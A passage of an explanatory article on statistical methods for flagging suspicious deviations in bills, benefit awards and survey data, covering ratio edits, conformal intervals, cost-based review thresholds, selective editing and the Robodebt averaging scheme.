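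Suppose that 60 of 100 customers pay a flat fee, which rises by 3 percent, while 20 customers' bills rise by more than that and 20 by less. The median ratio is 1.03, and the middle 60 scores, including both quartiles, are zero. The limits are therefore also zero, whatever the value of C, and the check flags all 40 other customers, even one whose bill rose by 3.1 percent. D'Orazio reports that in 2018 Hidiroglou and N. Emond suggested replacing the quartiles with the 10th and 90th percentiles when more than a quarter of the ratios are the same. In this example those percentiles fall among the 40 other customers, so the limits are no longer zero.

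That remedy also fails if nearly everyone's payment changes by the same percentage, as happens with the yearly increase in Social Security benefits. But the agency can then calculate the expected payment from last month's benefit and flag any payment that differs from it by more than rounding, so it doesn't need a statistical measure of spread.

Quartile-based limits are also less reliable for small groups. Statistics Canada's routine will run on as few as three records, but the agency recommends at least 10 per group. The table above has only nine bills, so one unusual household can shift a quartile and change the limits for all the others.

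### Skewed data and resistant fences

The symmetric transformation in the Hidiroglou-Berthelot edit does not make all data symmetric. Sridharma's *A New Edit Method* reports that when the US Census Bureau used the edit on its yearly survey of state and local government payrolls, it either flagged too many correct values or missed too many real outliers. Payroll data are mostly skewed, with a long tail on one side.

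Sridharma also built an artificial data set in which half of the values rose fivefold and the other half fell to a fifth. The edit flagged only the falls, although a fair test would treat both halves alike. The ratios are 5 and 0.2, and the ordinary median of an even number of values is the midpoint of the middle two, here 2.6. Before the size weight is applied, a fivefold rise scores only 0.92 relative to that median, while a fivefold fall scores −12.

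Sridharma's alternative takes the natural logarithm of r/r_M, multiplies it by the same size weight, and ranks cases by the result, ignoring its sign. For an even number of cases, it uses the geometric mean of the middle two ratios. That mean is 1 in the artificial example, so rises and falls get equal scores there. The method needs only U, since reviewers can work down the ranking until they run out of time. With U = 0.5, the wrong bill among the nine electricity bills scores 51.5, far ahead of the $1,100 bill at 10.6 and the $60 bill at 10.2. The last two have changed places because a logarithm grows more slowly as a ratio gets larger.

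On real payroll data from 2014 and 2015, the original edit flagged 62 values, and 52 of them were also among the logarithmic method's top 62. Sridharma prefers the logarithmic method because the ten values that only it selected had changed by a total of 6.9 million, against 0.5 million for the ten that only the original edit selected. This shows that the logarithmic method favours large payrolls, but not that it finds more errors. Its ten values had changed by factors of 1.4 to 2.8, while the original edit's ten had changed by factors of about 5 to 13, including one that fell from 26,482 to 2,571. A wrong benefit payment would be more likely to show a large proportional change of this kind.

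Resistant fences are simpler. The agency finds the first and third quartiles of the ratios and the distance between them, the interquartile range. It then flags any ratio more than k interquartile ranges below the first quartile or above the third. *Statistical Methods for Developing Ratio Edit Tolerances for Economic Data* (Thompson and Sigman, 1999) tested k = 1.5, 2 and 3 on US Census Bureau data. The fences are called "resistant" because a few extreme values hardly move the quartiles. When limits are based on the average and standard deviation, a few huge errors can widen them enough to go unflagged, an effect known as masking.

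Skewed data cause trouble here as well. The quartiles of the nine electricity ratios are 0.67 and 0.95, so the interquartile range is 0.28. With k = 3, the fences are −0.18 and 1.80. A ratio of two positive bills can't be negative, so even a very large fall would not cross the lower fence. The check would flag the correct $60 bill and pass the $40 one that was missing a zero. If the agency calculates the fences from the logarithms of the ratios and then converts them back, they are 0.23 and 2.75, and the check flags both bills.

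Thompson and Sigman found this difference in real data. In a survey of manufacturers, fences with k = 3 usually worked well without transformation. Data from a census of retailers, service firms and other businesses were far more skewed, and most of the lower fences were negative. The Census Bureau needed to take logarithms of these data, and k = 4 worked better in three of the five trade areas. With fewer than about 30 values, however, the transformation gave limits too wide to use.

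Fences also don't account for business size. Ratios vary more among small businesses than among large ones, so a single pair of fences flags too many small businesses and too few large ones. Thompson and Sigman suggest separate fences for each size group, which have part of the same effect as the exponent U and are easier to explain to a customer.

They also warn against using statistics where logic gives the answer. A firm's payroll for a whole year can't be smaller than its payroll for the first quarter, so the ratio of annual to first-quarter payroll must be at least 1. The fences they calculated from past data went as low as 0.85 and would have accepted a ratio of 0.86, although one of the two figures had to be wrong.

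### Tolerances that follow a forecast

The methods described so far compare cases with one another at a single point in time. An agency with a long enough data series can instead forecast what is normal for the coming month and set its limits around the forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics began doing this in October 2025 for its Producer Price Index, which tracks the prices US producers receive.

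Firms report their prices every month, and an economist has to verify any price change larger than the "tolerance" for the firm's industry. Economists used to set these tolerances from their knowledge of the industry when a new sample of firms came in. The tolerances then stayed fixed until someone changed them, so an industry whose prices jump every spring had the same tolerance in April as in October.

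Velic and colleagues describe the replacement. For each industry and month, the bureau takes the largest tenth of all price increases and finds their median. An ARIMA model, which forecasts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors, predicts this figure for the next month. The bureau also looks at how wrong the model's earlier forecasts were. It calculates the median error and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of the errors from that median. The upper tolerance is:

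forecast + size of the median error + 2.5 × median absolute deviation

If the forecast is 6 percent, the median error is 0.5 points and the median absolute deviation is 1 point, an economist has to verify increases above 9 percent. A similar calculation for price cuts gives the lower tolerance. The bureau avoided the standard deviation because a few extreme errors can inflate it and because forecast errors may not follow a normal distribution.

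The bureau leaves out industries until they have 24 months of data, which more than 80 percent do. Some fall short because a new classification has merged or renumbered them. When portfolio management and investment advice became one industry, for instance, the new code had almost no history of its own. The bureau could join the old series by hand but lacks the staff. A benefit office that merges two programmes, as Arkansas did with its home care, interrupts its baselines in the same way.

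The bureau had planned to load the new tolerances into its production system automatically. It dropped the plan, partly because it lacked resources and partly because economists sometimes want to see more cases than the model would flag, such as after an industry changes how it sets prices. The model's figures now go to a dashboard, and each economist decides whether to adopt them, keep the old tolerance or choose another.

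The new tolerances are generally wider than the old ones, so they should produce fewer flags. Velic and colleagues say it is too early to measure the effect on workloads. Even a large reduction in workload would not show that the model is better, because wider limits always reduce the number of flags. To show an improvement, the bureau would have to count the errors that the old tolerances would have caught and the new ones miss.

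### Conformal intervals

The multiplier 2.5 in the bureau's formula is not tied to a particular rate of false alarms. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that works with any forecasting model, sets the width of the limits according to such a rate. *Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* (Hjort, Hermansen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to machine-learning valuations of homes in Oslo.

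The most practical version splits the past records in two. The agency trains its model on one part and measures the model's errors on the other, the calibration set. Suppose the calibration set holds 99 home sales, and the agency sorts the model's 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest is NOK 400,000, a home the model values at NOK 4 million gets an interval from NOK 3.6 million to 4.4 million.

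If the new home is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that it could just as well have been any one of them, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. Its error therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the interval has a 90 percent chance of containing the true price. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve, and the model doesn't have to be good, though a bad model will produce wide intervals.

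To check outputs, the agency would forecast each one from earlier records and calibrate the intervals on past outputs it has confirmed as correct. A 90 percent interval then contains about 90 percent of correct new outputs. This limits the share of correct outputs that are flagged, but not the share of flags that are false. If an office has 10,000 bills and 100 are wrong, the interval would flag about 990 of the 9,900 correct bills. Even if it also flagged every wrong one, precision would be only 100 out of 1,090, or about 9 percent. The interval also doesn't guarantee any level of recall, because a wrong bill that falls inside it passes.

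Exchangeability fails when a tariff or a benefit law changes. An interval labeled 90 percent may then contain far fewer than 90 percent of the correct outputs.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but an agency has only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that an unlucky calibration set can give poor coverage. With 99 calibration cases, actual coverage varies around 90 percent with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

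The most serious limit for the people affected is that the 90 percent is an average over all cases. Suppose an office values 9,000 flats and 1,000 villas, and its intervals contain the correct value for 95 percent of the flats and 45 percent of the villas. The overall figure is 90 percent, but the check would flag 5 percent of correctly valued flats and 55 percent of correctly valued villas. Hjort and colleagues found that ordinary conformal intervals for Oslo homes were too wide in some areas and too narrow in others. *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that coverage can be especially poor for outlying groups, which are often the ones that matter most. In a benefit system, these might be very large families or people with rare disabilities.

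No method can fix this completely. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that guaranteed coverage for each case is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Coverage for each group is possible, for example by calibrating villas and flats separately, but each group then has fewer calibration cases. Norway faced the same trade-off when it divided its housing market into smaller price areas. As a compromise, Hjort and colleagues gave nearby sales more weight than distant ones, which made coverage more even across Oslo in a data set of 26,362 apartment sales.

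Selecting cases after calculating the intervals also weakens the guarantee. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) includes a test on house sales restricted to homes with high predicted prices. Ordinary 90 percent intervals missed the true price of those homes much more than 10 percent of the time. So an office that calibrates on all its bills but reviews only the largest can't rely on the stated rate.

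### Records with many fields

A bill or tax record has dates, categories and account codes as well as an amount, and an unusual combination of them can point to an error even if the amount is ordinary. Anomaly detectors learn what such records normally look like and score each one by how much it differs from that norm.

A detector can score well while finding mostly one type of anomaly. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five types of anomaly in the ledgers of four real companies and examined which entries an auditor would see with time to check only a limited number. In the largest ledger, with about 280,000 entries, three of the detectors looked almost perfect because on average 98 of their first 100 entries were planted anomalies. But at least 95.8 of those were of a single type, entries posted to an account the company had never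 used before.

The cause was how the software represented the data. These detectors learn to reconstruct normal entries and give high scores to entries they reconstruct badly. The researchers had given each account its own column, so the detectors had never learned to reconstruct the column for an account without any history, and entries using such accounts received the highest scores. When the researchers instead represented accounts by how often they occurred, the detectors largely missed one kind of unused account.

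Gronewald and colleagues expose this one-sidedness by dividing the review budget equally among the anomaly types and giving no credit for anomalies found beyond a type's share. With 100 reviews and five types, each with at least 20 anomalies, a detector that finds only one type can score at most 0.2 out of 1. The three apparent winners scored at most 0.226. A detector that compares each entry with its most similar neighbours found a third as many anomalies, but of several types, and scored at least 0.284.

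Another test used an artificial ledger with eight kinds of anomaly and a detector that learns from the auditor's decisions. Feedback raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40 to 68, but the number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. The auditor can label only what the detector ranks near the top, so the detector gets better at finding the kinds of error it already finds. In a tax or benefit office, the same process would raise precision year after year, while whole categories of error might never reach a reviewer.

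## When a deviation should go to a human reviewer

Each of these methods requires the agency to choose a number, such as C in the Hidiroglou-Berthelot edit, k in the resistant fences or the 90 percent in a conformal interval. The costs of reviews and errors determine the right choice.

### The cost rule

Suppose a system has produced an award that differs from its baseline. The agency can send the award out or hold it for a reviewer. Five quantities matter:

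- p, the chance that the award is wrong, given its deviation
- d, the chance that a reviewer finds the error if there is one
- L, the loss that correcting the error prevents
- c, the cost of the review
- h, the harm of delaying an award that was correct all along

The expected gain from a review is p × d × L. The agency pays c whatever the reviewer finds, and with probability 1 − p the award was correct and the delay did harm for nothing. So a review is worthwhile when

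p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × h

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of error at which a review pays:

p > (c + h) / (d × L + h)

With d = 0.9, L = £400, c = £15 and h = £10, the right-hand side is 25/370, or about 7 percent. An award with a 10 percent chance of being wrong is therefore worth reviewing, even though it is probably correct.

An agency can estimate c from its staff costs and d by planting known errors among the cases, but L and h are harder to estimate. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published figures that give a rough idea, although they concern a fraud-risk model rather than a comparison with past records. The model screens requests for advances, which are repayable sums for people awaiting their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that the model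 directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected. That puts L at roughly £700 at most. According to DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), people whose requests were flagged by the model and then approved by staff waited a median of one day longer than those whose requests went through automatically.

Waits can be much longer. In the 2018 tax season, US refund fraud programmes delayed legitimate refunds by about 40 days, and in some cases more than 80 percent of the returns they selected were legitimate, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2019), a watchdog inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If each day of waiting costs a household £2 and the other values stay as above, the break-even p is about 5 percent for a one-day delay and about 22 percent for a 40-day delay. A check with a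 precision of 20 percent would therefore be worth using with a one-day delay but not with a 40-day delay. An agency that speeds up its reviews can justify flagging more cases.

### One million awards

An agency makes a million awards, of which 0.5 percent are wrong. Its check flags 80 percent of the wrong awards and 3 percent of the correct ones. It therefore catches 4,000 of the 5,000 errors and wrongly flags 29,850 of the 995,000 correct awards. Its precision is about 12 percent, because only 4,000 of the 33,850 flagged awards are wrong. Reviewing every flagged award at 20 minutes each takes about 11,300 hours, a year's work for about seven people.

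Seven out of eight flags are false, even with a false alarm rate of only 3 percent, because there are 199 correct awards for every wrong one. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true here. Catching every error would raise precision only to 14 percent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 21 percent.

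With the values above, reviewing all the flags prevents losses of £1.44 million. It costs about £508,000 in staff time and £299,000 in harm from delays, which leaves a net gain of about £634,000. If the agency repaired its software so that the base rate of wrong awards fell below about 0.27 percent, the same check at the same threshold would cost more than it saved.

The average also hides flags that aren't worth reviewing. Suppose the check flags every award that differs from the last one by a factor of at least 1.2, up or down, and past reviews give these figures:

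| Larger award ÷ smaller award | Flags | Wrong | Share wrong | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.3 | 12,000 | 360 | 3% | −£166,800 |
| 1.3 to 1.5 | 11,000 | 880 | 8% | £50,600 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 7,850 | 1,260 | 16% | £269,950 |
| Over 2 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 50% | £480,000 |

Only 3 percent of the smallest flagged deviations are errors, below the 7 percent needed to break even. Raising the threshold from 1.2 to 1.3 would increase the net gain to about £801,000 and free 4,000 hours, but it would also let through another 360 wrong awards and lower recall from 80 to 73 percent. The agency should therefore set the threshold where the expected saving from reviewing the least suspicious flag equals the cost of the review. Average precision can be well above 7 percent even when the threshold is too low.

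### Chow's rule and learning to defer

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) addresses the same problem in pattern recognition, where a program must decide when to decline to classify something. Under what is now known as Chow's rule, if the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the program should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is wrong is at least c. The cost rule gives the same cut-off if L is 1, the reviewer finds every error and delay does no harm.

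*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and c = 0.2. The program answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no if it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines. The answer is yes whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the program doesn't need the exact value. Likewise, an agency only needs to know whether p is above 7 percent for each award.

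Estimates near the cut-off can still put awards on the wrong side. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimates contain errors, a separate cut-off for each class gives a better balance between errors and rejections, and reports a test on remote-sensing images. This is a reason for a benefit office to check the 7 percent against results separately for groups such as pensioners and families with children, because the same deviation may mean different things for each.

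Chow's rule also treats the penalty for declining, c, as fixed. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c vary from case to case but still doesn't model the person who takes over. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the human's decision and called this "learning to defer". Their example is a program that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should decide despite its low confidence. Madras and colleagues proved that learning to defer reduces to the fixed-penalty approach when the human does equally well on every case.

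The cost rule partly accounts for reviewers' mistakes through d, the share of errors they find. If reviewers found only half of the errors instead of 90 percent, the break-even p would rise from 7 to 12 percent, and reviewing all 33,850 flags would lose about £6,000. The rule leaves out the chance that reviewers turn a correct award into a wrong one. If they did this to 2 percent of the correct awards, at a cost of £400 each time, h would rise by £8 and the break-even p would be about 9 percent.

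A reviewer's accuracy also varies over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that uses a person's recent results to decide whether to send them the next case. It performed better than systems that ignore time, though the tests used simulated experts.

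The decision to review should also depend on the backlog. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) studied language models that can refer doubtful questions to a limited pool of experts. The best policy refers a question when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the marginal cost of review, which includes the extra waiting that one more case causes for later ones. Suppose that reviewing one more award delays ten others, and each delay costs £2. The review then costs £35 instead of £15, and the break-even p rises to 12 percent. An agency that keeps the same threshold all year will therefore review too much in its busiest month or too little in its quietest.

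### Percentages and amounts

Many agencies use a fixed percentage as the threshold instead of calculating one. In 2022, Wisconsin adopted a 20 percent threshold for deciding whether the income people report for health coverage is compatible with data from other sources (Wisconsin DHS, *Reasonable Compatibility Threshold for Health Care*, 2022). A fixed percentage is easy to program and to explain to a claimant.

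It is also crude, because neither p nor L depends only on the percentage. A 20 percent change in monthly income is ordinary for a waiter paid by the shift but unusual for a pensioner, so p differs. The same 20 percent is $100 for someone with $500 a month and $1,000 for someone with $5,000, so the amount at stake differs tenfold while the review costs about the same.

Fixing the false alarm rate has a similar weakness. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) uses a model that finds as many fraudulent applications as possible while flagging 5 percent of the legitimate ones. That target is right for only one ratio between the cost of rejecting a legitimate application and the cost of accepting a fraudulent one. According to the paper, if the ratio were five times higher or lower, the model that does best at 5 percent would no longer be the best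 choice.

Using a proportional limit and an absolute limit together comes closer to the cost rule. A large proportional change often means a higher p, and a large change in money usually means a higher L. If a deviation goes to review only when it exceeds both limits, ordinary changes in large bills will not be flagged. Errors in very small bills will also be missed, but L is low for those.

California's rules on health insurance subsidies combine a percentage limit with a dollar limit. Depending on the year's subsidy rules, the California Code of Regulations sets the income threshold at either the greater of 50 percent and $12,000 or the greater of 25 percent and $6,000. Under the stricter version, the $6,000 limit applies to incomes below $24,000. A household with $60,000 a year has a tolerance of $15,000, while a household with $12,000 has a tolerance of $6,000, which is half its income.

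If exceeding the limit triggers a demand for payslips, a wide tolerance spares poor households paperwork. But if an agency used the same formula to catch its own mistakes, a household living on $12,000 could lose $5,900 a year without the error being flagged. To catch such mistakes, the absolute limit has to be much lower or fall with the household's income.

### Why cuts need a lower threshold than rises

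A wrong cut of £400 can cost a poor household more than £400, because the household may then miss the rent, pay bank charges or borrow at high interest. If these consequences bring L to £1,200, the break-even p falls from about 7 percent to 2.3 percent. A wrong rise of £400 costs taxpayers £400, or less if the agency recovers the money.

The harm of delay is also a reason to review cuts more readily than rises, provided that the agency keeps paying the old amount during the review. Delaying a correct cut by a week gives the household slightly too much for that week, while delaying a correct rise leaves it without money it is entitled to and may need. So h is lower for cuts. With h at £2 for a cut and L still at £1,200, the break-even p is only 1.6 percent.

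Suppose that an award 10 percent above or below the previous one has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The agency should then review the cuts and pay the increases immediately. A symmetric measure such as the logarithm of the ratio is still useful, because it lets the agency choose the limits for cuts and increases deliberately instead of making them unequal by accident.

A wrong rise can also hurt the household. If the agency later reclaims the money, someone who has spent it in good faith ends up in debt. This raises L for rises and narrows the gap between rises and cuts. The gap probably remains for the poorest households, since they have at least had the money in the meantime, but a large overpayment that runs for years may be worse than a small cut that someone corrects in a month.

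US housing rules also treat falls and rises in a family's income separately, in different clauses. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, a local housing agency may decline to re-examine a family's income if it estimates that the income will fall by less than 10 percent. The agency can set a lower threshold, but the clause does not let it set a higher one.

### Selective editing

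If reviewers have only 6,000 hours, they can check 18,000 of the 33,850 flags, so they need to decide which to check first. Statistical offices do this with selective editing, which ranks records by how suspicious they are and how much they matter. Staff work down the list until they reach a cut-off score or run out of time.

Montoya Arroniz (2015), in *Selective Editing*, a handbook from the Basque Statistics Institute, gives the basic score for one figure in one record:

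score = influence × risk = (w × x̃) × (|x − x̃| / x̃)

x is the reported value and x̃ is the expected value, which is often last period's value adjusted for the general trend. The weight w is the number of businesses that the surveyed business represents. The expected value cancels out, so the score is w × |x − x̃|. An agency that checks its own awards has no survey weights, so w is 1 and the score is the difference in pounds. Ranking by this score alone would fill the list with large awards, as a fixed dollar limit does with large electricity bills.

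Offices can instead measure risk symmetrically for increases and decreases, as in the Hidiroglou-Berthelot edit. If a record has several figures, the office scores each one and combines the scores into a global score. Staff review records whose global score exceeds the cut-off, and software handles the rest (de Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2011, *The editing of statistical data*).

Both versions measure suspicion by the size of the deviation. Statistics Lithuania tried a score with a separate suspicion term on its quarterly survey of service companies. The score multiplies the difference between observed and predicted turnover by the survey weight and the suspicion term. Burakauskaitė and Nekrašaitė-Liegė (2022), in *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model*, found that a continuous measure of suspicion worked better than a yes-or-no one, which treats a barely suspicious record and a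 near-certain error alike.

If p measures suspicion and the difference in pounds measures impact, the score is close to p × L. When d, c and h are about the same for every case, the score ranks cases in the same order as the net gain from review. Suppose a family expects £2,400 a month and the system awards £1,900, with a 10 percent chance that the award is wrong. The score is 0.1 × £500 = £50. A pensioner expects £300 and gets £220, with a 50 percent chance of error, so the score is 0.5 × £80 = £40. If there is time for only one review, the family's case gets it, although the pensioner's award is five times as likely to be wrong and the cut takes more than a quarter of the pensioner's money.

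A statistical office can accept this because it publishes totals, in which errors in opposite directions cancel. But if a benefit office underpays one household by £500 and overpays another by £500, both households get the wrong amount even though the total is right.

The ranking also puts the same people last every time. A claimant who gets £80 a month can't reach a score above £80 from a cut, even if the award is certainly wrong. If reviewers always run out of time at a score of £100, nobody will ever check a cut to that claimant's award. De Waal and colleagues consider selective editing less useful for surveys of individuals than for surveys of businesses, because individuals usually have a similar influence on the results. Benefit awards differ in size, so the ranking would technically work, but the people at the bottom are often those whom an error would harm most.

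Ignoring small cases can make even totals less accurate. In 2005 Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped running its usual checks on businesses with a turnover below £250,000 in parts of a yearly survey. The number of flagged records fell by 45.7 percent among the short questionnaires for the catering sector. Silva, Bucknall and colleagues report in *A Generic Tool To Assess Impact Of Changing Edit Rules* that the harm to the estimates could be substantial if nobody took further action on the small businesses' records.

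A benefit office can reduce the problem by measuring impact as a share of the household's income. If the awards in the example are the households' whole income, the pensioner scores 0.5 × 27 percent, or about 13, and the family scores 0.1 × 21 percent, or about 2. The office could also reserve some review hours for small awards. Both remedies change which awards are at the bottom of the list, but the office still won't know how many of the awards there are wrong.

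### A random sample of unflagged cases

To estimate recall, the share of wrong awards that get flagged, the agency has to review some unflagged awards chosen at random. This also gives small claimants some chance of a review.

In the example, 966,150 awards have no flag and 1,000 of them are wrong, about one in 966. A sample of 1,000 of these awards would contain one error on average and often none. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. If reviewers found exactly ten, the agency would estimate 966 missed errors and a recall of 4,000 out of 4,966, or 81 percent. The estimate is rough because the sample contains so few errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 69 to 90 percent. If reviewers overlook the same share of errors in flagged and unflagged awards, the recall estimate doesn't change, because both counts fall in proportion.

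Checking 10,000 awards takes about 3,300 hours, less than the 4,000 the agency would save by no longer reviewing the smallest deviations. The agency can also draw part of the sample after payment, so those claimants don't have to wait. But a 1 percent chance of review each year does little to protect any one claimant. The sample mainly helps small claimants indirectly, by showing the agency that their awards contain many errors and need a lower threshold.

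Without a random sample, a mistaken threshold can also go uncorrected. In the system Saketos and colleagues describe, feedback on whether an answer was right comes only from expert review. If the first few reviews make one kind of answer look reliable, the system stops sending that kind for review and never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using a pessimistic estimate of reliability for any kind of answer it has seldom tested. A benefit office that raised its threshold after a month that happened to have few errors would have the same problem, and a permanent random sample would be a simpler solution.

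The IRS has long separated audits meant to estimate how much tax people underreport from audits meant to raise money. It chooses about 15,000 tax returns a year at random for the first purpose, and picks returns that look likely to yield money for the second. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used data from the random audits to test whether one selection could serve both purposes. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield raised a lot of money but badly biased the population estimates. Adding a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias but was not guaranteed to eliminate it.

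Their own method does guarantee unbiased estimates. It groups returns by predicted yield and samples more often from the high-yield groups, but every return has a known chance of selection. The IRS can then weight each result by the inverse of that chance. In a benefit office, an error found among awards with a 1 in 20 chance of review would count as 20 errors, and one found among awards with a 1 in 200 chance would count as 200. The office could get a better estimate of recall from the same review hours by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where errors are probably more common. However, one unexpected error in a thinly sampled group can change the estimate a lot.

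Henderson and colleagues also found that the methods that brought in the most money led to audits of more high earners and fewer people whose returns needed no change. People usually object to random audits because they fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. That objection is weaker when the agency is checking its own arithmetic and can do so from its files.

DWP mixes a random control group with the advance requests its model flags, and doesn't tell reviewers which requests the model chose. Based on the results, its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record of the system, reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. The ratio alone doesn't give the model's precision, which also depends on the fraud rate in the random group. If that rate is 1 percent, the precision is about 3 percent, and if it is 10 percent, the precision is about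 30 percent.

With L at £700 and the other values from the example, reviews save at least as much as they cost when at least 3.9 percent of the flagged requests are fraudulent, so the random rate has to be at least 1.3 percent. The department estimates that fraud and error account for £0 to £60 million of its £800 million in advances, or 0 to 7.5 percent. Its most senior official, Peter Schofield, told MPs that it couldn't be more precise because it has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

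## Why a deviation is not proof of error or debt

Reviews cost staff time, so an agency with more flags than reviewers may be tempted to skip the review and treat the flag itself as the answer. Australia did this between 2015 and 2019 with a debt recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt, and Michigan did it between 2013 and 2015 with unemployment benefits. Both compared the income people had reported to the benefit office with the income their employers had reported, and both relied on much the same reasoning:

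1. The two records disagree.
2. So the person misreported their income.
3. So the agency paid them too much, and they owe the difference.

Michigan's system often went on to conclude that the person had committed fraud.

A computer can establish that two records disagree, and that is enough for a flag. Conclusions about what a particular person did or owes are findings, and each needs evidence of its own.

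Two records can disagree even when both are correct, for example because one covers a year and the other a fortnight. The comparison can also be faulty. A royal commission's final report, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), found that Robodebt's software sometimes failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice. A person can also misreport income without owing anything, since benefit rules often let people earn a certain amount before their payment falls. Someone who forgets to report $50 but is still below that limit has received the right payment. An overpayment may also come from an honest mistake by the recipient or a mistake by the agency.

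### One tax record, three different debts

Australian law bases income support on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays $400 a fortnight, and each dollar a person earns above $300 in that fortnight reduces the payment by 50 cents.

A student works full time from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and earns $1,200 in each of 13 fortnights, or $15,600 in total. In January the student stops working to study, claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reports no income and receives $5,200. The employer reports the year's pay to the tax office, so the tax record shows $15,600 while the benefit record shows no income, and both are correct.

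Robodebt dealt with such discrepancies by income averaging. The software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer reported, which could be the whole financial year. For the student, this gives $600 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would have been $250 instead of $400, so the software calculates an overpayment of $150 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $1,950 in total. The scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the demand to $2,145, even though the student owes nothing.

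Other people could have the same $15,600 on their tax record:

| Person | True overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Worked July to December, claimed from January, reported truthfully | $0 | $1,950 |
| Worked July to December, claimed all year, reported no income | $5,200 | $3,900 |
| Earned $600 every fortnight, claimed all year, reported no income | $3,900 | $3,900 |

The person in the middle row was entitled to no benefit while earning $1,200 a fortnight, so the agency overpaid $400 in each of 13 fortnights. Averaging moves half of the income into fortnights without work, where the first $300 doesn't count, so it understates the debt by $1,300. The method is correct only for the person with a steady income, and it overcharges someone who was honest and undercharges someone who hid a job.

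In September 2019, Australia's Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, also concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. That evidence had to show that the person had earned a consistent amount each fortnight, over periods that exactly matched the ones the employer had reported.

If the student's employer had given the real dates of employment, the software would have placed the income in July to December and found no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year, so whether the student got a demand could depend on how the employer filled in a form.

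### How Robodebt removed the review

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year it selected about 20,000 files for manual review, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more specific pay information. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that it reflected their real earnings.

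Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of what came after it. DHS sent people the employer's figure and told them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software averaged the income and DHS demanded repayment of the resulting debt. It could deduct money from their current benefits, send debt collectors or take their tax refund.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, DHS staff tested the averaging on cases from 2010–11, and 94 percent of them produced an overpayment, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). That figure measures only how often averaging produces a debt, so it does not show that nearly everyone with a discrepancy owed money. The student in the example would have counted towards the 94 percent. A separate DHS calculation found that averaging increased debts by about 13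 percent, so the department had a sign that the method changed the results.

The scheme also depended heavily on people not responding. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. DHS wrote to the addresses on file, although the debts went back years and some people had moved or no longer checked their online accounts. People who never saw the letter supplied no evidence about their income, but the software averaged it anyway when no reply came.

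Replying didn't always help. Some people confirmed the employer's name and the amount because they had earned that amount during the year. Nobody warned them that the software would then average it. The student could have truthfully confirmed the $15,600 and received a false debt as a result.

People who wanted to contest the figure needed old payslips. The scheme went back about five years, but the department's website, at least at first, told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or were unhelpful. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could hardly point out what was wrong with it. By 27 January 2017, four months after DHS moved from about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 notices a week, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 percent of those the online system had processed.

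### Legal warnings and missed corrections

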